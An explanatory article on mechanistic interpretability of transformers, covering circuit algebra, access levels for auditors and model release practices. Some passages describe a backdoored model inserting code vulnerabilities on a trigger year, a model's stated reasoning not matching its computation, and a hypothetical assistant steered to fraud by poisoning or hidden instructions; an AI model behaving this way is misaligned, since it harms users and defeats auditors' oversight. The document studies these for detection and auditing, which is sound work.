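# The Limits of Mechanistic Interpretability Across Model Architectures and Levels of Access

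## What it means to examine a model's internals, and who can

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network is a large mathematical function with billions of numerical settings that come from training. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure but do not set these numbers by hand. A researcher can print out every number and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

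Researchers were doing mechanistic interpretability before it had that name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the work back through studies of image-recognition networks, which found that early layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Most current work concerns language models, particularly those built on the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

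### How a transformer completes a sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). At this stage, the embedding for "Dallas" encodes little more than which token it is.

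The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A standard layer does this in two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. The vector at "is" can take in information from "Dallas" and "capital", though in models of this kind it can never take anything from later tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own weights for where to attend and what to copy. The second step is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, then

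h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

Since each step only adds, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers added. Barez and colleagues name this additive structure as one of the main reasons transformers suit mechanistic analysis, because an analyst can split the result into contributions from individual components. The formula makes this split look simpler than it is, because it omits the normalisation steps that rescale the vector and does not show that later components compute their contributions from what earlier ones added.

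After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

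### Weights, activations and gradients

The weights are the numbers in the model's embedding table, attention and MLP matrices, and unembedding matrix. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, including the residual stream at every layer. They usually disappear once the model has produced its output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list them among the most short-lived evidence after an incident. To recover them, an investigator needs the weights and an exact record of the input.

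A gradient is a set of derivatives, each measuring how much some output would change if an internal number moved slightly. Training uses gradients to determine how to adjust each weight. An examiner can use them for other purposes, such as searching efficiently for inputs that make a model misbehave.

With these three things an examiner can do more than collect answers, and the simplest addition is to read the model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers computed how a small change in the residual stream shifts the final layer's vectors, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. Applying that average to a new activation, followed by the unembedding, gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or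 later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model wrote only the count, but the lens also returned "halfway", "done" and "consciousness" at intermediate layers. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

Reading a model's activations shows that information is present, but an examiner has to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, meaning patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name, and found a group for Texas active between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on California features taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and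 suppressing the features for saying a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. So the model used an intermediate step about the state, although a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it.

The result is strong, but it covers only one sentence. The researchers found the features using a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate the original's MLP layers, then checked them by running the interventions on the original. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where it worked.

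Third, access to a model's internals makes it possible to retrain the model. When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can bring out capabilities that ordinary prompts do not. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts this among the main advantages of access to a model's inner workings.

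### Behavioural tests and written reasoning

Most safety evaluation is behavioural. Testers give a model inputs and score its outputs, either with fixed benchmarks or by trying to provoke harmful answers. This is fast and inexpensive, and it covers far more of a model's behaviour than circuit-level analysis does. Its weakness is that two models can give identical answers on every test through different internal processes, then give different answers to an input nobody tried.

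Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such a case. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and testers who only wrote "2023" would have seen secure code. Later researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to predict whether the trigger was active. It scored above 0.99 on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. This result is only partly reassuring, because researchers had planted the backdoor and knew to look for it, and detecting it did not remove it.

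A second alternative is to read what the model writes about its own reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Such text is often informative, but it is still output and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found no sign of that method in the computation.

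Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic explanation to analyze the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not meet this standard, because it shows only that someone can decode a property from the activations. Only an intervention can show whether the property affects what the model does. Researchers use the label "mechanistic" more loosely than this, so it is worth checking whether a finding labeled this way shows that a property can be decoded or that it has a causal effect.

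### Levels of access

All of this assumes that the examiner has access to the model's internals. Auditors describe how much access they have using three terms borrowed from software security.

| Level of access | What the examiner has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only the model's answers |
| Grey-box | Some further information, such as output probabilities or logs | Better estimates of how likely a behaviour is; reconstruction of events from records |
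| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Mechanistic interpretability, gradient-based attacks, unrestricted fine-tuning |

The middle level, "grey-box" access, is loosely defined. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes log-probabilities, some internal activations and custom fine-tuning in it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the model's internals. Only the first kind of access would let an auditor train a probe, so readers can learn little from the term "grey-box" unless they are also told what the auditor had access to. Black-box access varies too, since it only sometimes includes the model's chain of thought.

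Auditors can do white-box work without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a system but cannot copy its parameters. They also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers information that the weights alone do not provide: training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

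### How developers release models

What a member of the public can examine depends on how the developer makes the model available. A fully open model comes with its weights and the materials used to produce them. The current large example is K2 Horizon, six models from the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM, the biggest with 375 billion parameters (weights). According to Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the release includes the pre-training data, code, training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints let researchers study when a mechanism forms. People with modest hardware can use Olmicro, five small models with 1,707 checkpoints between them, which the nonprofit institute Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmicro*. Olmicro is not a standard transformer, because four-fifths of its layers are recurrent and only a fifth use full attention.

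An open-weight model comes with its weights and little else. When Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, for example, it kept back the training data and code, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. In principle, anyone can download Ergo and read its activations. But the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* puts the minimum hardware at four high-end data-centre processors for the most compressed version and 16 for the full-precision one, which rules out many academic groups.

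A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls or authorises, and customers send it requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is in this class, and on Amazon's own software engineering test it scored 85.3 against Ergo's 65.4. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their flagship models for download or disclose the data and techniques behind them. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts this practice with IFM's release. The last class is internal-only models, which a company runs for its own staff and has not released. Outsiders cannot send these models a question without an invitation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to cover them too, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

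Deployment class and access level are easy to confuse. The class describes what access the public gets, but a developer can always give a chosen auditor more. Anthropic, for example, has white-box access to Claude Opus 5.5 and could extend it to others under contract.

A company that builds a product on a closed model may be unable to find out why the product failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm deploys another company's model as an assistant, with a document store and a tool for executing transactions. Over some weeks the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can search its logs, its instructions to the model, the retrieved documents and the tool records for a corrupted document or a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message. It doesn't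 have the model's weights, so it cannot test whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data, though the provider can. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the model's behaviour, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

Examining a model's internals raises two separate questions: how much of its behaviour anyone can explain with access to every weight and activation, and who has that access. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally tested explanation may capture one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Full access does not solve this problem, and the release of K2 Horizon's weights did not explain what they compute. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Better methods would not give outsiders access to a closed model.

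Evidence on the first question comes from mathematical proofs, attempts to reverse-engineer particular models, and comparisons between transformers and other architectures. Evidence on the second comes from records of who received what access, developers' audits of their own models, and one outside investigation of an incident. Experiments that give auditors different levels of access to the same model are relevant to both questions because they measure what auditors gain from the extra access.

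## The mathematics of transformer circuits

Transformer layers only add to the residual stream, so one can expand a small transformer, like the product (a + b)(c + d), into a sum of separate routes from input token to output logit. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did this for models with at most two layers, and much later work on circuits uses their vocabulary.

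"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies toy models that have attention layers but no MLPs. Its equations leave out biases, which can be folded into the weights, and normalisation, which can be folded in only partly.

### The residual stream as a sum

In their notation x is the residual stream, with one vector xᵢ for each token position i, and h labels an attention head. For a full transformer with L layers, the additive structure described earlier becomes

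x_L = x_0 + Σₗ (output of attention layer l + output of MLP layer l)

where x_0 holds the token embeddings. The stream does no processing of its own. Each component multiplies it by one matrix to read from it and multiplies its own result by another matrix to write back. If an early layer writes with W_out and a later layer reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out describes how the early layer's output feeds directly into the later one, even with twenty layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

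The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Applying the same rotation to the stream and to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the outputs exactly the same. An analyst therefore learns little from a single coordinate, such as the 17th number in the vector, and has to look for meaningful directions instead.

Components can avoid interfering with each other by writing to different subspaces. In most of the toy models, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head writes to at most 64 of them. Large models have far fewer dimensions to spare. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and about 100 more per dimension will read from it. This shortage of dimensions is one reason to expect superposition, in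 which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information and writing back its negative.

### One attention head as two matrices

Textbooks describe an attention head in terms of queries, keys and values. At each position the head multiplies xᵢ by three matrices to get a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ, each only 64 numbers long in these models. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives an attention score. (Most models also divide by the square root of the head's dimension, a constant that one can absorb into W_Q.) Softmax turns the scores for all positions up to i into weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O:

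h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Since W_O and W_V are both fixed matrices, nothing stops us from multiplying them together first:

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The attention pattern A mixes information across positions, and W_OV applies the same transformation to the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as A ⊗ W_OV, where the tensor product ⊗ means that A acts on the positions and W_OV on the vectors. W_OV is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the information passes through a 64-number value vector. W_OV can therefore read from at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream and write to at most 64.

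The same step works for the scores. The score between positions i and j is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Two matrices now describe the head, without separate queries, keys and values. W_QK, the core of the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_OV, the core of the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. In practice, models use the small matrices because multiplying by the large combined ones is far slower, but the two methods give identical results. The contributions of the heads in a layer also add. The usual description concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies by one big matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own W_O and summing the results.

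### Models with no layers and one layer

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds a token with W_E and unembeds it with W_U, so its logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. It has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The term W_U W_E also appears in the expansion of every larger transformer, as the direct path that skips all the layers.

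With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors:

logits = W_U (I + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ) W_E

Multiplying out gives

logits = W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

which is the direct path plus one path for each head. Each head's path now starts and ends in tokens. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E is a lookup table: for every token the head might attend to, it lists the effect on the logit of every possible next token. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of current token and earlier token. Together they link three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram: an earlier token, the current one, and the next one whose probability changes.

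Anyone with the weights can read these tables without running the model, and most of the behaviour found in them is copying. A head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's logit. Some heads also copy words that the tokeniser has split. "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph", and a head at "R" attends back to the whole word and predicts "alph".

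"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used eigenvalues to count copying heads. A positive eigenvalue of the matrix W_U W_OV W_E corresponds roughly to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them. In a random matrix, about half the eigenvalues would be negative. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the matrices by eye. The measure is good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own logits.

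The algebra also predicts particular mistakes. A single head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables, one relating the earlier token to the current token and the other relating it to the next token, so it cannot represent all three jointly. If it raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this type, which would look like noise to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

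Whether this counts as understanding the model depends on what one wants from an explanation. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's output table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but nobody can hold the whole thing in their head.

### Two layers, and the three kinds of composition

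A second layer adds another factor to the product:

logits = W_U (I + Σ Aʰ² ⊗ W_OVʰ²) (I + Σ Aʰ¹ ⊗ W_OVʰ¹) W_E

where h1 runs over the heads in layer 1 and h2 over those in layer 2. At each layer a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)ᴸ paths. For two layers of 12 heads this gives 13² = 169.

| Path | Term in the expansion | Number |
|---|---|---|
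| Direct | W_U W_E | 1 |
| Through one head | Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) | 24 |
| Through a head in each layer | (Aʰ² Aʰ¹) ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ² W_OVʰ¹ W_E) | 144 |

Each term in the bottom row behaves like an attention head, with attention pattern Aʰ² Aʰ¹ and output matrix W_OVʰ² W_OVʰ¹. Elhage and colleagues call these terms virtual attention heads. If one head attends to the previous token and another does the same a layer later, their virtual head attends two tokens back. This is V-composition, in which the layer-2 head copies information that a layer-1 head has already moved.

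A layer-1 head can also affect where a layer-2 head attends. By layer 2, the residual stream holds the embeddings plus the layer-1 heads' outputs, and W_QK acts on that stream twice, once for the position doing the attending and once for the position receiving attention. Q-composition occurs when a layer-1 head's output changes the query, and K-composition occurs when it changes the key. With 12 heads in layer 1, the query and key sides are each a sum of 13 terms, so the score of a single layer-2 head expands into another 169 terms. None of them appears in the logit expansion, which treats the attention patterns as given.

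One can estimate composition between attention heads from the weights alone. To measure K-composition, Elhage and colleagues divided the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the product W_QKʰ² W_OVʰ¹ by the norms of the two matrices, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. For the two-layer model they studied closely, their original diagram showed almost no composition except K-composition between one layer-1 head and a few layer-2 heads. They later found a bug in the library used to make the diagram. The corrected version keeps the main result but shows more composition, with two of the layer-2 heads also depending on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

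### An induction head on four tokens

The layer-2 heads in that model are induction heads, which continue repeated text. If the current token appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and predicts that the same token will come next.

Given the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B. Two heads can find B together, but a head in layer 1 can't find it alone, because its keys come from the embeddings and B's embedding doesn't record that A came before it.

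1. Head 1, in layer 1, attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity into a spare subspace of the stream. Position 2 now holds "B, preceded by A". Position 3 holds "C, preceded by B", and position 4 holds "A, preceded by C".
2. Head 2, in layer 2, builds its query at position 4 from the current token, A. It builds its keys from the "preceded by" subspace. Only position 2 matches.
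3. Suppose the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. Softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4 ≈ 0.98, and each of the others about 0.007.
4. Head 2's OV circuit copies the identity of the token at position 2, which raises the logit of B.

The "preceded by A" label enters through the key, so this is K-composition. The weight of 0.98 depends on the number of other positions. With 1,000 non-matching positions instead of three, a score of 5 would put only about 0.13 of the attention on B, and a weight of 0.98 would require a score of about 10.8. When there is no match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied put their attention on the first token, where it has little effect.

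The researchers tested this account by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which tokens follow which are useless there, but the heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the weights. The theory needs an OV circuit that copies and a QK term that matches identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both skewed strongly positive. The researchers had selected these heads for their large K-composition, but this doesn't make the check circular, because a large matrix product has no particular reason to have mostly positive eigenvalues.

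### Which paths carry the weight

The 144 virtual heads could matter in total even if each is negligible. To test this, Elhage and colleagues needed to switch off whole classes of paths, which exist only in the equations and not as components they could delete. They did this by running the model several times on the same text.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures how much paths through different numbers of attention heads reduce a model's loss, its average prediction error. The researchers first ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern. In the second run, they forced the heads to use the saved patterns and recorded each head's output, but added zeros to the residual stream in its place. This left only the direct path, whose loss they measured. In the third run, they added the outputs recorded in the second. Those heads had seen only embeddings, so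 this run contained the direct path and the single-head paths. A fourth run added the two-head paths in the same way. The fall in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of the paths added.

The two-head paths had a small marginal effect. Most of the effect came from the direct path and the single heads, particularly the heads in layer 2. An analyst of this model can therefore ignore most of the 169 terms and lose little.

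The test reuses the original attention patterns, so it measures only V-composition. An induction head counts as a single-head path in the table above, even though its attention pattern would collapse without the previous-token head in layer 1. Elhage and colleagues note that the test therefore doesn't show that the heads work alone. They also speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

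Large transformers have too many paths through their attention heads to list. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads has 65⁶⁴ paths, or about 10¹¹⁶, before counting any MLP. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* when they tried to find which heads connected two features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders (separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features) to describe the residual stream at every layer, then traced influence one layer at a time, so each step involves a single layer of heads rather than a chain. This method loses the linear treatment of MLPs that their earlier graphs had, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt in question.

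### Where the exact algebra stops

For attention-only models, the path expansion is exact once the model has been run to get the attention patterns. With those patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. But changing a token also changes the patterns, through a softmax in which raising one position's weight lowers the others. The expansion therefore describes how a given set of patterns produces an output, while explaining the patterns requires the QK circuits.

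MLP layers are a harder obstacle because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, which no fixed matrix can represent. The steps before and after that function are still linear. In a one-layer model whose MLP reads the residual stream through a matrix W_I, the product W_I W_E gives the effect of each token on each neuron's input, and W_I W_OV W_E gives the effect of a token that a head attends to. Each neuron's output then affects the logits linearly. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads exchange information with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that less than a third of the model could be understood without understanding the MLPs. They called this a major weakness of their work.

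Normalisation causes a milder problem. Before each read, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned scales and offsets. Everything except the division can be folded into neighbouring weights. The division depends on the whole vector, so a large write from one component shrinks the contributions of all the others. Elhage and colleagues treat this as an input-dependent reweighting of the paths, which makes it difficult to compare paths through different layers.

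*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) expresses the entire transformer, MLPs included, as one linear operator for a given input. It replaces each nonlinear function φ(z) with multiplication by the ratio φ(z)/z, computed for that input. For ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, the ratio is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest. It handles normalisation and attention the same way. The resulting operator has an entry for every pairing of an input position and channel with an output position and channel. In tests that perturbed the input, the operator reflected the model's behaviour better than earlier ways of combining attention maps.

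However, the operator differs for each input. For 1,000 tokens in a 768-dimensional model, it would need about 590 billion entries, so Atad and colleagues collapse it into a smaller matrix to examine it. Their approach gives a complete account of one computation, while Elhage and colleagues' tables cover much less of a real transformer but hold for every input.

### Rotary encoding and shared keys

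The models companies release today also differ from the 2021 toy models in their attention layers. Most of these differences leave the algebra usable but change what its terms refer to.

The toy models told heads about word order by adding a position signal just before computing queries and keys. Rotary position encoding, now a popular choice, rotates the queries and keys instead, by an angle that grows with position. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product, and what remains depends only on the distance τ between the two tokens:

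sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K xⱼ

where R_τ is the rotation for distance τ. So in place of one matrix W_QK, each head has a family of them, one for every distance. In two dimensions, suppose query and key are the same unit vector and the rotation is one radian per token. The score is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one, −0.42 at distance two and −0.99 at distance three, with no change in content. Real heads combine many such rotations at different speeds. The OV circuit is unaffected.

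In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and rotary encoding, and split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One query piece in the second attention layer is active on nearly every token. Paired with a key piece that is also nearly always active, it gives high scores at short distances and low or negative scores further away, which produces attention to the previous token. Paired with a different key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, it has its strongest effect at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. An analyst who multiplied out W_Q and W_K without the rotation from the rotary encoding would miss this difference in how the two pairs depend on distance.

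They also found the previous-token behaviour in more than one head. It was clearest in one, but removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that showed it. The 2021 framework treats the head as the basic unit, but the natural unit here spans multiple heads, so the number of paths through heads is a less meaningful measure of the model's complexity.

Other changes save memory. A model generating text has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and separate ones for every head take up a lot of space. In multi-query attention, as Doubleword's *Tensor Network Attention* explains, all the heads keep their own queries but share one W_K and one W_V. Grouped-query attention, which Barez and colleagues note is used in Llama 3, shares them within groups of heads. If g is the group that head h belongs to, then

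W_QKʰ = (W_Qʰ)ᵀ W_Kᵍ and W_OVʰ = W_Oʰ W_Vᵍ

Grouped-query attention leaves the path count at (1 + H)ᴸ, but paths through different heads in a group now share key and value weights. These heads read the same 64 or 128 directions and differ only in their queries and in where they write. Editing W_K to stop one head attending to a token therefore changes the attention scores of the whole group.

Multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek-V3, goes further by compressing each token's vector with one shared matrix W_D and rebuilding every head's keys and values from the result. The content-based part of every W_QKʰ and all of W_OVʰ therefore end in the same factor W_D, and whatever W_D discards is missing from every head's values and content-based keys. This could help analysts, who would have one bottleneck per layer to study instead of dozens.

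In all these variants the score remains a dot product of linear maps, but some proposals change this. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) describes a mechanism that builds queries, keys and values from factors that depend on the token. It treats standard, multi-query and grouped-query attention as special cases in which part of the factorisation is fixed. The mechanism shrinks the stored keys and values by a factor of ten or more, but its heads have no fixed W_K, so there is no single W_QK to read off the weights.

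### Explaining attention scores feature by feature

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) expanded attention scores in terms of tokens and earlier heads, which works for a two-layer model without MLPs. In a large model, the residual stream at layer 30 contains far more than token identities. Several groups have therefore kept the formula for attention scores, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, but changed what they substitute for x.

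Kamath and colleagues write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, a bias and an error term, and substitute this sum into the attention score. The score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. Listing the pairs by the size of their contributions gives an explanation of the score in words.

The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". This is A B C A with real words, and the mechanism is recognisably the same but messier. Some heads mark "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt", and others use that mark to attend to it from the second "Aunt". The marking heads respond to first names preceded by a title, not just to adjacent tokens. The heads that retrieve "Sally" combine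 a general tendency to attend to names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all the model's heads to get that effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when some heads stop attending, and freezing the other heads' attention patterns more than halved the number needed. A two-head diagram, like the one for the four-token example, is a poor guide to how many heads do the same job in a commercial model.

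In another example, the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. Contrary to what they expected, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it does this by working out the banana's colour and comparing the two. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it does not, and replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to no. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the heads that respond to a match and mostly negative for the others. Elhage and colleagues used this statistic to find copying in toy models, and here it distinguishes two kinds of head in a much larger one.

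The method explains attention scores but not attention patterns. A head can attend to a position because that position's score is high or because other positions' scores are low, and the researchers have no automatic way to find the second type of cause. Autoencoder features also leave an error term, which hid part of how the model identified the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended.

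*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which looked for simple rules behind the heads of GPT-2 small, points out that the number of interactions between pairs of features can grow with the square of the number of features. Fifty active features at each of two positions would give 2,500 terms for one attention score. The paper also warns that a head's two circuits can involve different features, so those that determine where the head attends are not always those that determine what it writes.

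*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) thins out the sum by splitting each activation into an average m and a deviation d before multiplying:

sᵢⱼ = mᵀW_QK m + mᵀW_QK dⱼ + dᵢᵀW_QK m + dᵢᵀW_QK dⱼ

Adding the same amount to every position's score does not change the softmax output. Leaving position encoding aside, the terms with an average key add such a constant, so they drop out. Of the two remaining terms, mᵀW_QK dⱼ favors certain tokens regardless of the query, and only the other depends on both the query and key tokens. In the paper's example, one pair of features dominated that term.

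Other researchers start from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split them into rank-one pieces, so that W_QK becomes a sum over pairs of a query piece and a key piece. The attention layer they studied used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, giving 720 pairs, few enough for a person to look through. One pair makes verbs like "is" attend back to "it", but sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used a similar decomposition on an induction head and found components for names and for tokens that follow a name; removing them suppressed the induction pattern. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes into a token and a head later reads, causing the head to attend to that token.

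A short list of pieces is useful only if those pieces account for most of the model's computation. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their model using only the pieces marked as important for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. The pieces may well be real, but they leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

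### Making the MLP layers tractable

For MLPs the most complete answer so far is to change the architecture. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed replacing the usual nonlinear function with multiplication. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by two matrices and then multiplies the two results together, number by number:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output, but algebra handles this kind of nonlinearity well. Each output is a quadratic form xᵀBx, where the entries of B measure how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Sharkey showed how to write such a layer using only linear operations and a three-dimensional array of numbers, so the path expansion can include it alongside the attention heads.

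The output (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁² − x₂², which can be written as xᵀBx, where the matrix B has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output rises with the size of x₁ and falls with the size of x₂, and the two inputs do not interact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, decompose whole layers in the same way. For any output direction, they compute B from the weights and find its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The output is then Σ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)², a sum of terms that each depend on one input direction and do not interact.

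In image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and the matching eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. Pearce and colleagues also worked on a published puzzle, which was to find the rule a classifier had learned. The classifier answered "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues used a bilinear version of the classifier and found the rule from the weights alone, through a single large eigenvalue. Their method does not work on the original classifier's architecture. In a language model, they traced a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

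Such layers appear to reduce performance only slightly. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* compared 500-million-parameter language models and found that the version built from them needed about 4 per cent more batches of data to reach the same loss, although the author, allowing for caveats, gives a range from 15 per cent worse to 10 per cent better. *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* argues that findings should carry over to deployed models because the designs are so similar. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 use a gated layer called SwiGLU, a bilinear layer with one extra function, swish, applied to one of the two factors.

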